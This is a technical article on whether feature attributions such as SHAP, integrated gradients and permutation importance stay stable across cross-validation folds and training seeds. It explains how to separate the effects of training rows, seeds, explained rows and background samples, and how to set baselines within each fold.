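# Stability of feature attributions across cross-validation folds, and whether averaging them gives a reliable ranking of inputs

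## Attributions, folds and what a ranking is meant to describe

Feature attribution methods explain a machine learning model's output by scoring its inputs, called features. Features are the columns of a data table, such as age or blood pressure in a table with one row per patient. An attribution is a score for how much one feature contributed to the model's output on one row. Analysts usually want a single list of which features matter most, so they combine each feature's attributions over many rows into one score, called its global importance.

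The scores behind that list change when the same kind of model is trained on slightly different rows or from a different random seed, sometimes enough for two features to swap places. A common response is to train several models by cross-validation, score the features in each, and rank them by their average scores. Whether this ranking is reliable depends partly on how much the scores vary and partly on what the ranking is meant to describe, which analysts often leave unstated.

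### Scoring the features

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, and used it to divide a model's output among features. They called the result SHAP. A feature's SHAP value is the change in the model's expected output when that feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known:

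$$\phi_j(x)=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v_x(S\cup\{j\})-v_x(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is a set of features already known, and $v_x(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(z)\mid z_S=x_S]$ is the average output of the model $f$ over rows that agree with row $x$ on the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before feature $j$. The attributions for a row add up to $f(x)$ minus the model's average output. For a linear model with independent features, the attribution of feature $j$ is $w_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[x_j])$, the weight times the feature's distance from its average. If such a model of apartment prices adds \$2,000 per square meter and the average apartment has 60 square meters, then floor area gets an attribution of +\$40,000 for an apartment of 80 square meters. Software usually fills in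 the unknown features from a background sample of other rows, so the attributions depend on the sample chosen.

For neural networks, where one can differentiate the output with respect to each input, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients. The method compares the output at row $x$ with the output at a chosen baseline $x'$, such as an all-black image, and splits the difference by accumulating each feature's gradient along the straight line between them:

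$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x)=(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

These attributions add up to $f(x)-f(x')$. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where integrated gradients and Shapley values differ. The model outputs the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the row is (1, 3). The first input is smaller all along the line from the baseline to the row, so integrated gradients credit it with the entire output of 1. Shapley values give each input one half, because the output rises to 1 only when both inputs have changed from zero, whichever changes last. Both calculations are correct, so two analysts can get different rankings from the same trained model by using different methods.

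Permutation importance is older. Breiman, in *Random Forests*, introduced it in 2001 for ensembles of decision trees. It compares the model's error on rows where someone has shuffled column $j$ with its error on the same rows intact:

$$\mathrm{PI}_j=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}L\bigl(f,\tilde D_{j,m}\bigr)-L(f,D)$$

$L$ is the average loss, and $\tilde D_{j,m}$ is the data after the $m$-th shuffle of column $j$. The scale varies between papers. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) uses the increase in expected loss, as above, while *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression* (2024) uses the fall in $R^2$, the share of variance that the model explains.

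Permutation importance is already one score per feature. SHAP and integrated gradients need a further step, and the usual one is the mean absolute attribution over a set of $n$ rows:

$$I_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\phi_j(x_i)\bigr|$$

The absolute value matters because, in the linear case above, the plain average of $w_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[x_j])$ over the background rows is exactly zero for every feature, however large the weight.

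SHAP and integrated gradients attribute a model's output to its inputs, whether or not that output is correct, while permutation importance measures how much the model's accuracy depends on each input. If a model has overfitted to a column of pure noise, that column can have a large mean absolute SHAP value but a permutation importance near zero on held-out rows.

### Cross-validation and the seed

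K-fold cross-validation randomly divides the rows into K parts of about equal size, called folds. The analyst trains a model on K−1 folds, tests it on the remaining one, and repeats this until each fold has been held out once. With five folds, each model trains on 80% of the data, and any two models share three quarters of their training rows. With ten folds, they share eight ninths. The K models are therefore much less independent than K models trained on separate data would be.

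Repeated cross-validation runs the whole cycle again with fresh random divisions. Three repeats of five folds give fifteen models, which evens out the luck of any one division but adds no new data. Nested cross-validation deals with tuning. Many algorithms have settings, such as the depth of a tree, that someone has to choose, and in the nested scheme a second cross-validation inside each training set makes the choice. The held-out rows then play no part in it. Simon (2006), in an editorial on cancer classifiers, put the general rule this way: on each reduced training set the model-building algorithm must start from scratch, with no information from the rows left out. (Statisticians also use "nested cross-validation" for a different scheme, one that estimates how uncertain a cross-validated error is.)

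Training a model involves random choices, such as a neural network's initial weights or the rows sampled for each tree. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so two runs on the same rows with different seeds can produce different models.

*Performance of models for monitoring sustainable development goals from remote sensing* (2026) contains a typical application. The analysts divided 86 data points into five folds, retrained their model for each, shuffled every feature 200 times per fold, and pooled the 1,000 scores for each feature. Because these scores come from only five models, they give a very good estimate of the noise from shuffling but a rather poor one of the variation from retraining.

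### A running example

Suppose an analyst runs five-fold cross-validation on a model with four features and computes their global importance in each fold.

| Feature | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Fold 4 | Fold 5 | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | .40 | .42 | .38 | .41 | .39 | .400 |
| B | .31 | .18 | .33 | .20 | .32 | .268 |
| C | .22 | .33 | .19 | .34 | .21 | .258 |
| D | .07 | .06 | .09 | .05 | .08 | .070 |

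The means give the order A, B, C, D. A is first and D last in every fold, but C ranks above B in folds 2 and 4. The means of B and C differ by only .010, although their attributions differ by at least .09 in every fold. B's attribution is never within .04 of its mean, so the .268 in the last column describes none of the five models particularly well.

May the analyst report "A, B, C, D"?

### Early signs of the problem

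Statisticians observed this kind of instability long before SHAP. In 1983 Diaconis and Efron reanalyzed data on 155 hepatitis patients, from which an earlier analysis had picked four important variables out of 19. They drew 500 bootstrap samples (drawn with replacement from the original rows), repeated a similar selection in each, and found that none of the four variables was selected in more than 60% of the samples.

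Breiman (2001) retells the episode in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* and calls the general phenomenon the "Rashomon effect", after the film in which four witnesses agree on the facts but tell different stories. The effect occurs when many different models have about the same error. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a linear regression. Many of the resulting models will usually fit within 1% of the best one, and quite different variables can appear important in them. Breiman also reports removing a random 2–3% of the training rows and getting a very different decision tree with almost the same test error. Training a small neural network 100 times from new random weights produced 32 distinct solutions of about equal accuracy. The data did not change between those runs, so the differences came from the seed alone.

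A few years later the same problem appeared in cancer research, where several groups had published lists of genes whose activity predicted patients' outcomes. *Prediction of cancer outcome with microarrays* (Michiels, Koscielny and Hill, 2005) reanalyzed the seven largest studies. Each study had split its patients into training and validation sets only once, and the reanalysis used many random splits instead. The gene lists depended strongly on which patients were in the training set, and in five of the seven studies the predictions were no better than chance. *Microarrays and molecular research* (Ioannidis, 2005), a commentary in the same issue of *The Lancet*, called for studies totaling several thousand patients, 100 times more than was then standard.

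Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, ruled out differences between laboratories or methods by using one data set of 96 patients and one method, which ranked 5,852 genes by their correlation with survival and kept the top 70. They repeatedly drew 77 of the 96 patients and compared the resulting lists. Any two such draws share at least 58 patients, which is close to the overlap between two training sets in five-fold cross-validation. Two lists had on average only 33.7 of their 70 genes in common. With bootstrap samples, which overlap less, the figure fell to 12.2. The lists differed because many genes had similar correlations with survival. With 77 patients, a gene's correlation fluctuated by about 0.1 from sample to sample, while the leading genes' correlations all lay between 0.3 and 0.5. Seven other groups of 70 genes, some from far down the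 ranking, predicted survival as well as the top 70 did.

Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006), in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, calculated that breast cancer studies would need several thousand patients before two gene lists typically shared half their genes. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, tested part of this by merging eight data sets into one of 1,372 samples. Lists derived from 600 samples each shared 16.56% of their genes on average, but the predictions agreed in up to 94.61% of cases with only 300 samples.

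Ranking four features is much easier than ranking several thousand genes, and the top-70 lists of 2005 came from simple correlations, not an attribution method. But Kim found stable predictions alongside unstable lists, and the same problem persists with newer tools. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) tested common importance methods, including Shapley values and integrated gradients, on many tabular data sets with repeated random splits. The importance scores were often unstable and notably less stable than the predictions, and more accurate models did not have more stable scores. An analyst therefore can't assume that a ranking will be stable because accuracy is good in every fold.

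### The model, the procedure and the population

Suppose a regulator asks a bank which features drive its credit model's decisions. That question is about one trained model. An engineer who retrains the model every month and wants to know which data feeds are worth paying for is asking about the training procedure (the algorithm, its settings and its tuning) across whatever training sets and seeds it is run with. An epidemiologist who wants to know which exposures carry information about a disease is asking about the population behind the data, and uses models only to study that population.

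Each of these is a possible target of the ranking. Write $I_j(D,s)$ for the global importance of feature $j$ in the model that a procedure produces from training rows $D$ and seed $s$. The targets are then

$$\underbrace{I_j(D,s)}_{\text{deployed model}}\qquad\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D',s'}\bigl[I_j(D',s')\bigr]}_{\text{training procedure}}\qquad\underbrace{\theta_j(P)}_{\text{population}}$$

where the expectation runs over possible training sets and seeds, and $\theta_j(P)$ depends only on the distribution $P$ of the data. An example of $\theta_j(P)$ is the permutation importance of feature $j$ in the best predictor anyone could build. Some software already makes part of this distinction. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a package for the statistical language R, separates model importance, computed on one trained model, from learner importance, for which the package retrains in every resampling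 iteration and aggregates the scores.

What the analyst in the running example has computed is

$$\bar I_j=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}I_j(D_{-k},s_k)$$

with $D_{-k}$ standing for all rows outside fold $k$. Each term is one draw of the quantity inside the procedure's expectation. If the rows are independent draws from the population, the average is therefore centered on the procedure's importance, with one qualification about size. The fold models learn from $(K-1)/K$ of the rows, so with 500 rows and five folds the average describes the procedure at 400. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) makes the same point about cross-validated error, which is usually a little pessimistic because models tend to improve with more data. For importance the direction of the shift is harder to predict.

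The analyst usually trains the deployed model afterwards on all the rows, so it is not one of the K models in the average. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, studied what this means for prediction error in least-squares linear regression with normally distributed noise. They proved that, for given feature values, the cross-validated error is statistically independent of the true error of the model fitted to the full data. This is because the cross-validated error depends only on the residuals, the true error depends only on the fitted coefficients, and the residuals and coefficients are independent in this setting. So cross-validation can estimate how well the procedure does on average, but it gives no information about whether this particular fit is better or worse than that average.

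The theorem does not carry over directly to importance scores, which depend on the coefficients themselves. A least-squares model trained on 80% of the rows tends to have coefficients close to those of one trained on all of them, so for stable procedures like this the fold average is a fair approximation to the deployed model's scores. It can be a poor approximation for the procedures Breiman described, where a few missing rows or a new seed produce a different model. In either case, it is simpler to compute the attributions on the deployed model itself.

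It is harder to get a ranking that describes the population. Molnar, Freiesleben and König treat permutation importance as an estimate of a quantity in the process that generated the data, and separate its sources of error. Retraining and averaging reduce the error from variation between trained models, and more shuffles reduce the error from random permutation, but statistical bias remains. For example, if the outcome depends on the product of two independent features, each centered on zero, a linear model will give both almost no importance in every fold, so the results will be consistent across folds but wrong. Rudin (2025) makes the related point in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that when many different models are equally good, the data cannot show which of them generated it.

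All K models are also trained on data from one sample, so a quirk of that sample affects most or all of them. Ignoring this dependence between folds can make estimates look more precise than they are. In a simulation by Bates and colleagues with 90 rows and 1,000 features, confidence intervals for prediction error that ignored it missed the true value 31% of the time instead of the intended 10%.

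The ranking "A, B, C, D" could therefore be any of three claims. It could describe the deployed model, but the table cannot settle that, because B might score well above or well below C in a model trained on all five folds. It could describe the training procedure, meaning that B scores higher than C on average over training sets and seeds. The evidence for this is that B led in three folds and C in two, and the models share most of their training rows. It could also describe the population, meaning that B carries more information about the outcome than C does, whatever model is used.

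## Planning splits and seeds so that the sources of variation can be told apart

In the running example, C overtakes B in folds 2 and 4. The table cannot show why, because up to four things may have differed between those folds and the others:

- the training rows
- the training seed
- the explained rows, over which the analyst averages the attributions (usually each fold's own held-out rows)
- sampling noise in the attribution method, such as the random shuffles of permutation importance, or the random background sample and random feature subsets in Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model

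The source of the variation matters because it determines the remedy. More computing time on a single trained model reduces sampling noise, and explaining more rows makes the average over rows more stable. Retraining with several seeds averages out the seed's effect. If the variation comes from the choice of training rows, only more data will help much.

Ordinary cross-validation varies these sources together. The model for fold 2 trains on folds 1, 3, 4 and 5, and the analyst explains it on fold 2. Moving to fold 3 changes both the training rows and the explained rows. The seed also changes unless the analyst fixed it, and the background sample changes if the software draws it from the training rows.

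Fixing the seed holds the randomness constant for some algorithms but not others. In a neural network, it gives all the folds the same initial weights. In an ensemble of trees, it typically fixes which positions in the training table each tree samples, but those positions hold different rows in different folds.

### Experiments that changed several things at once

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, measured the effect of this mixing on a standard data set of 569 breast tumors with 30 measurements each, which gives 435 pairs of features. They trained 50 models with XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the ones before. They called a pair unstable if its flip rate was above 10%. They found 162 unstable pairs when every seed came with its own division into training and test rows, and 102 when all 50 models used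 the same division and only the seed varied.

Caraker and colleagues conclude that randomness in training accounts for about 63% of the instability (102 of the 162 unstable pairs) and the changing test set for the rest. That conclusion is too strong, because the training rows also changed with every division. The instability of the other 60 pairs may come from the training rows, the explained rows or both. Counts of pairs above a threshold also don't add up the way variances do. A pair with a flip rate of 8% from the seed alone needs only a small contribution from another source to cross the threshold.

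A further comparison in the same paper comes closer to isolating the effect of the training rows. Fifty models, each trained on a different random 80% of the rows with the seed fixed, produced 45 unstable pairs. Fifty models trained on the same rows with different seeds produced 67. On these data, changing the seed disturbed the ranking at least as much as changing some of the rows, although the least stable pair had a slightly higher flip rate when the rows changed (0.51 against 0.47). The seed-only count was 102 in one experiment and 67 in the other, so it evidently depends on details of the set-up, and comparing such counts across papers would be misleading.

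The seed matters only if training uses it. XGBoost uses it when sampling rows or columns for each tree. With that sampling turned off, Caraker and colleagues got identical rankings from all 50 seeds. XGBoost's default row-sampling rate is 1.0, which means no sampling, not 0.8 as their paper states. An analyst who changes only the seed and keeps the other defaults will therefore train the same model every time, and may mistake the identical results for perfect stability.

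In a larger experiment on seeds, *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) trained 100 XGBoost models with the same settings but different seeds. The data were records of 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan, with 79 features after encoding, and each tree used 80% of the rows and 80% of the columns. The models were almost equally accurate, with an area under the ROC curve (the chance of ranking a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter) between 0.774 and 0.781. The credit limit was the most important feature in 96 of the models and second in the other four, but one indicator of repayment status took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st.

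Agreement between the 100 rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.98 over all features, 0.93 among the top five and 0.34 among six features of middling importance. The study selected those six because their ranks varied most, so 0.34 describes the worst cases. Even so, overall agreement can be very high while the positions of some features are close to arbitrary.

The study attributes all this to the seed. However, it describes the training data only as a randomly selected 80% of the accounts, so the 100 models may not all have been trained on the same 80%. If the program drew a new split for each seed, the result combines the effects of the seed and the training rows, as does the count of 162 above. Using separate seeds for the split and for training, and reporting both, avoids this ambiguity.

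### Designs that vary one source at a time

Each source has a design that isolates it:

| Source | Vary | Hold fixed | New models needed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling noise | The attribution method's random choices | Trained model, explained rows | No |
| Explained rows | The set of held-out rows | Trained model, background sample | No |
| Training seed | The seed | Training rows, explained rows, background sample | Yes |
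| Training rows | The fold or split | Explained rows, background sample, set of seeds | Yes |

Designs that need no new models usually take the least compute, so they are worth running first. To measure sampling noise, the analyst repeats the explanation of one trained model on the same rows, say 20 times, with new random choices each time. If B and C swap ranks across these repeats, the method needs more samples per explanation before comparing folds can be very informative.

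For the explained rows, a formula is often enough. Global importance is a mean over $n$ rows, so the choice of rows gives it a standard error of $s_j/\sqrt{n}$, where $s_j$ is the standard deviation of feature $j$'s absolute attributions. If $s_j$ is .30 and a fold has 50 held-out rows, the standard error is .042, about four times the gap of .010 between the means of B and C. With 500 rows it would be .013. (To compare two features, the analyst should use the standard deviation of their row-by-row difference, because both scores come from the same rows.)

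The more thorough solution is to set some rows aside before cross-validation begins and explain every model on them. Differences between the models' scores then cannot come from the explained rows. However, no model can train on those rows, and anything peculiar about them affects all the scores. An analyst with little data may prefer to keep the ordinary folds and use the formula to judge how much of the variation could come from the explained rows.

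### Crossing folds with seeds

An analyst can separate the effect of the training rows from that of the seed by training a model for every combination of fold and seed. Suppose the analyst in the running example does this with three seeds and explains all fifteen models on the same rows, using the same background. The table gives the importance of B minus that of C. The column for seed 1 repeats the original five models.

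| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fold 1 | .09 | .16 | −.01 | .08 |
| Fold 2 | −.15 | .03 | −.18 | −.10 |
| Fold 3 | .14 | .19 | .03 | .12 |
| Fold 4 | −.14 | −.19 | .03 | −.10 |
| Fold 5 | .11 | −.08 | .12 | .05 |

The overall mean is still .010, but in four of the five folds the order of B and C now depends on the seed. Write $Y_{ks}$ for the entry in fold $k$ and seed $s$, with $K$ folds and $S$ seeds. The spread within each row of the table estimates the variance due to the seed:

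$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}=\frac{1}{K(S-1)}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\bigl(Y_{ks}-\bar Y_k\bigr)^2$$

The spread of the fold means $\bar Y_k$ around the overall mean $\bar Y$ reflects the training rows, but not only those. Each fold mean is an average over just $S$ seeds, so the fold means would differ somewhat even if the training rows made no difference at all. The estimate for the training rows subtracts this part:

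$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{rows}}=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(\bar Y_k-\bar Y\bigr)^2-\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{S}$$

In the example, the seed variance is .0106. The fold means have a variance of .0107, and subtracting .0106/3 leaves .0072 as the variance due to the training rows. The seed accounts for about 60% of the variance in a single model's score difference, and the training rows account for about 40%. With one seed per fold, the variance between folds would be about .0178. Averaging three seeds in each fold reduces it to .0107, and averaging ten reduces it to .0082. Using more than ten seeds reduces it very little further.

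These estimates are rough because five folds give only four degrees of freedom for the training rows. The subtraction sometimes produces a negative number, which analysts usually treat as zero. If each model is explained with its own random background sample, the seed variance also includes noise from that sampling. The analyst can estimate this noise by explaining one model several times with different background samples, then subtract it.

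The formulas also assume that the effect of seed 2 in one fold is unrelated to its effect in another. That is reasonable for trees that sample rows. For a neural network, a seed that sets the same initial weights in every fold may shift the attributions in all the folds in the same direction. In that case, a two-way analysis of variance is appropriate because it estimates a separate effect for each seed.

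The method has a long history in educational measurement, where it is called generalizability theory. A researcher there might ask how much of the variation in test scores comes from the examiner and how much from the choice of questions. Ma and Zhang (2026) apply it to machine learning in *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks*, treating the split into training and test rows as another source of variance.

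### When the attribution method is the noisy part

Caraker and colleagues also trained 20 small neural networks on the breast cancer data and explained them with Kernel SHAP. Across the 20 networks, 380 of the 435 pairs were unstable. To see how much of this instability was sampling noise, they explained one network 20 times, each with a different random background sample.

| What varied | Unstable pairs | Mean flip rate |
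| --- | --- | --- |
| The network (20 networks) | 380 | 0.28 |
| The background sample (50 rows) | 47 | 0.03 |
| The background sample (200 rows) | 18 | 0.02 |

The worst perimeter and the worst area, two nearly interchangeable measurements, swapped places in the ranking in 40% of comparisons between networks, but never when only the background sample changed. So the instability on these data came mostly from the networks. If the runs followed the paper's usual practice of splitting the data anew for each seed, the differences across the 380 pairs reflect different rows as well as different initial weights.

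Kernel SHAP's random sampling of feature subsets adds noise, as does the background sample. The method estimates attributions by fitting a regression to the model's outputs for many subsets of features. Trying every subset usually takes too long, so it starts with those that include or leave out very few features, then draws at random from the rest. *Shaping Up SHAP* (Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues, 2024) explained one row of one fixed model 20 times, using 200 subsets each time. The lists of relevant features had an overlap of only 0.74, where 1 means identical lists.

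Their remedy was to choose a budget that required no random sampling. With 15 features, 30 subsets include or leave out exactly one feature, and another 210 include or leave out exactly two. A budget of 30 or 240 subsets therefore uses complete groups and gives the same answer every time. That answer is still an approximation, so identical results between runs do not show that the attributions are accurate. TreeSHAP, the version for tree models, does not need to sample subsets.

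Sampling noise can be the larger source of variation. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, used separate seeds for the model and the explanation. They varied the model's seed with the explanation settings fixed, then varied the background sample with the model fixed, using five runs of each kind and 100 background rows. On two small data sets, with 392 and 988 rows, attributions generally differed more between models than between background samples. On two data sets of about 45,000 rows, they differed more between background samples. A likely reason is that models trained on more data resemble each other more, while a background sample of 100 rows stays just as noisy.

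The effect extended to the top-ranked feature. For a neural network called FT-Transformer on the larger of the two credit data sets, which has 45,000 borrowers, the top feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. On the two small data sets, the top feature stayed first in about 96–97% of runs.

These results do not contradict those of Caraker and colleagues, whose data set was small. The two papers also measured different things. Hwang and colleagues compared attributions for one row at a time, whereas a global ranking averages over many rows. Averaging removes most of the noise from random subsets if each row gets its own draw. It removes less of the noise from the background sample, because all the rows share it and an unusual sample can shift all their attributions together. An analyst with a large data set and a small background sample should therefore check how much the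 background sample affects the ranking before running more seeds.

Hwang and colleagues used only the first of five folds, so the training rows never changed. They varied one seed at a time instead of crossing the seeds, so their design cannot show whether some models are harder to explain consistently than others. Neither seed fully controlled the random choice of subsets, although the budget covered every subset for the three data sets with ten or fewer features. Computing time probably explains some of these limits. Explaining 9,000 borrowers once, in a single configuration, took about 24 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

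### K-fold cross-validation or repeated random splits

With $n$ rows and $K$ folds, each model trains on $K-1$ folds, or $n(K-1)/K$ rows. Any two models leave out different folds, so they have the remaining $K-2$ folds in common, or $n(K-2)/K$ rows. The share of one model's training rows that the other also uses is therefore

$$\frac{n(K-2)/K}{n(K-1)/K}=\frac{K-2}{K-1}$$

Any two training sets share three quarters of their examples with five folds and eight ninths, or 89%, with ten. Using more folds makes each training set more like the full data, but it also makes the models more alike, so attributions will tend to agree more across ten folds than across five, even if the ranking is no more trustworthy.

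The alternative is to draw a new random split each time, for example 80% for training and 20% held out. A row in one training set then has an 80% chance of being in any other, so two models share 80% of their training rows on average. K-fold training sets of the same size overlap slightly less, and no other scheme could reduce the overlap further, because two training sets overlap least when they leave out entirely different rows. K-fold also holds out every row exactly once, and it is the more efficient choice for a table of folds and seeds. Random splits allow any number of models and any training share, so they are more useful when the analyst wants to vary the size of the training set.

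Because the training sets overlap, the crossed table can understate how much scores would vary with new training data. If a score behaves like a simple average over the training rows, the correlation between two models' scores equals the share of rows they have in common. With five folds, the variance between folds is then a quarter of the variance between models trained on separate samples of the same size, and with ten folds it is a ninth. In the running example, the .0072 for the training rows would become about .029, well above the .0106 for the seed. Real scores are not simple averages, so the factor of four is only a guide. Still, the crossed table alone does not show that the seed would be the main source of variation with new data.

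If the analyst splits the data in half and trains one model on each half, the training sets don't overlap. Tian and Zalesky (2021), in *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity*, used this design to test models that predict people's abilities from brain scans. They drew 400 unrelated people, divided them into halves of 200, trained a model on each half, and repeated the procedure 100 times. They compared the two models' feature weights with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for identical weights and around 0 for unrelated ones.

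For models of cognitive performance, reliability between the halves was below 0.3, and below 0.4 when they doubled the sample. They also ran ten-fold cross-validation within each half and measured agreement between the folds, as many earlier studies had done. This inflated the reliability estimates, as expected when training sets share 89% of their rows.

Because half splits train each model on only half the data, agreement between halves is likely to understate how consistent models trained on all the rows would be. The two designs err in opposite directions, so an analyst who can run both learns more than from either alone.

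In any design, related rows need to stay on the same side of the split. Tian and Zalesky included only one person from each family, because siblings in opposite halves would have made the halves less independent than they looked. Several visits by one patient, or several loans to one customer, also need to stay together.

### How much data a stable ranking needs

Ma and Zhang trained random forests on 100 random 80/20 splits of three educational data sets and measured how much each feature's importance varied by dividing its standard deviation by its mean. This ratio was below 0.12 for each of the ten most important features in the data on 32,593 online students. It ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 for 649 secondary school students and from 0.18 to 0.41 for 145 university students.

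The smaller data sets were clearly more sensitive, but three data sets are too few to show that size was the cause. They also differed in how predictable the outcome was, with a linear model explaining 47% of the variance in the largest and only 4% in the smallest. The importance measure was different too. It adds up how much each feature improves the trees' fit to their own training rows, so there was no separate set of explained rows to hold fixed.

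Neuroimaging studies give a better idea of the effect of sample size, and later work in that field has partly overturned the pessimism of 2021. Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, had scans of 5,260 unrelated children, enough for halves of about 2,600. They grouped the research sites into ten clusters and used all 126 ways of dividing these into two sets of five, so that no site contributed to both halves. The intraclass correlation averaged 0.75 for measures of cognition, 0.57 for personality and 0.53 for mental health.

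These figures are for weights after the Haufe transformation, which replaces each weight with a measure of how closely the feature varies with the model's predictions. The raw weights of the same trained models remained unreliable even with 2,600 children in each half, so reliability depended on how the analysts scored the features. Chen and colleagues also found that feature scores were more reliable for the traits their models predicted more accurately. When they compared different algorithms within one group of traits, however, they found no clear relationship between accuracy and reliability, so choosing the most accurate algorithm would not consistently have given the most stable scores.

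Besides recruiting more people, scanning each person for longer may also help. *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, published in 2025, again compared separate halves, of 150 to about 400 people each, and examined the effect of scan length. A study planner may find it cheaper to measure each row more accurately than to collect more rows.

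## Setting the baseline inside each fold

Every attribution compares a row with a baseline, so an analyst who runs cross-validation has to choose a baseline for each fold. The cautious choice is to build it from that fold's training rows only, which extends Simon's rule for building models to explaining them. Some researchers consider this restriction unnecessary because the baseline is usually used only after training. For most data sets the restriction makes little difference to the ranking, and the size of the background sample often matters more.

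### The procedure

For each fold:

1. Fit the preprocessing (scaling, filling in missing values, encoding categories) on the training rows, and apply it unchanged to the held-out rows.
2. Build the baseline or background sample from the preprocessed training rows, and save it.
3. Train the model on the training rows.
4. Compute attributions for the held-out rows.
5. Store the attributions together with the model's output at the baseline. For a background sample, this is the average output over the sample.

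The stored output provides a check on each row's attributions, which should add up to the row's output minus the output at the baseline. With integrated gradients, a mismatch usually means the software used too few steps along the path.

Tochadse, Klawohn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating clinical and neuroimaging predictors for cognitive-behavioral therapy outcome in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, followed nearly this procedure with 119 patients, using seven folds repeated ten times. In each fold, they took the medians for missing values and the means and variances for scaling from the training patients alone, and they computed SHAP values only for held-out patients. However, none of their models predicted treatment outcome significantly better than chance, and they warn readers not to treat the top features as meaningful predictors.

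Encoding needs the most care when it uses the outcome. Target encoding replaces a category with the average outcome of its rows, such as the share of correct answers to questions on one math skill. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (Padi, Morampudi and colleagues, 2026) used it to predict whether students would answer correctly. The study divided each fold's training rows into five groups and encoded each row with averages from the other four groups, so that a row's own answer never entered its features. Held-out rows got the averages of all the training rows. Skills absent from training got a missing value.

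### What serves as the baseline

Integrated gradients compare each row with a single baseline input. Common choices are the training mean, zeros, and random noise with the mean and variance of the training rows. If step 1 standardizes the features, their training means become zero, so the first two choices are the same. In the original units, this zero baseline corresponds to slightly different values in each fold. Without standardization, zeros can be an impossible input, such as a patient with a blood pressure of zero.

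With any single baseline, a feature whose value equals the baseline gets no attribution. If the baseline is the training mean, a patient with average blood pressure gets zero attribution for blood pressure, however heavily the model relies on it. Noise avoids this, but one draw of noise is a poor baseline, so the analyst should average the attributions over many draws. The analyst should average before taking absolute values so that positive and negative errors can cancel.

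Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, tried both zeros and noise as baselines. Their neural network detects depression from EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity at 19 electrodes. The data came from 70 patients and 70 healthy people, and each person's recordings stayed in one fold. The scaling and the noise both used statistics from each fold's training data. They report consistently high rank correlations in the baseline comparison across the five folds, and conclude that the main pattern of important electrodes was reasonably stable.

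It is unclear which comparison this result describes. The methods section compares zeros with Gaussian noise, but the results section compares zeros with "subject-specific local baselines". Close agreement between zeros and noise would be plausible because both have a mean of about zero after standardization. Each electrode's score also averages over 400 time points per segment and thousands of segments, so random variation in the noise should largely even out.

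SHAP usually needs a background sample of many rows. Šarčević and Frid drew 40 random training segments per fold for DeepSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for neural networks. DeepSHAP's ranking of the electrodes had rank correlations of 0.36 to 0.44 with the rankings from the other four methods, while integrated gradients had correlations of 0.89 and 0.93 with two of them. The small background sample may have contributed to DeepSHAP's lower agreement, but they did not test other sizes.

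Path-dependent TreeSHAP needs no background sample because it uses the training-row counts stored in each branch of the tree. When a feature is absent, the algorithm follows both branches of any split on that feature and weights the results by those counts. The baseline therefore comes automatically from the fold's training rows, but it still varies between folds. Suppose a tree splits only on age and predicts a risk of .20 below 50 and .70 above it, and 60% of the training rows are below 50. With age unknown, the output is .6 × .20 + .4 × .70 = .40, so a 60-year-old gets an attribution of .30 for age. If another fold produces the same tree with 55% of its training rows below 50, the output with age unknown is .425 and the attribution is .275.

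TreeSHAP also has a version that uses a background sample. The Python package shap normally uses that version if the analyst supplies a background sample for a tree model, and the path-dependent version if not. An analyst should use the same version in every fold. The choice made little difference for Padi and colleagues, who ranked 13 features. Their rank correlations across folds, seeds and the two versions were all between 0.989 and 1.000. But their two data sets had 241,212 and about 2.6 million answers, and smaller data sets may not give such close agreement.

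### How much the held-out rows move the baseline

We can see in a linear model how much it matters whether held-out rows contribute to the baseline. As before, each feature's attribution is its weight times its distance from the background mean, $b(x-m)$. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) works through an example in which one feature completely determines another. The formula still holds there if SHAP fills in absent features without regard to the known ones, as most software does.

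Suppose there are $N$ rows in $K$ equal folds. Write $\bar x$ for the mean of all rows, $\bar x_k$ for the mean of fold $k$, and $\bar x_{-k}$ for the mean of the training rows when fold $k$ is held out. Then

$$\bar x_{-k}-\bar x=\frac{\bar x-\bar x_k}{K-1}$$

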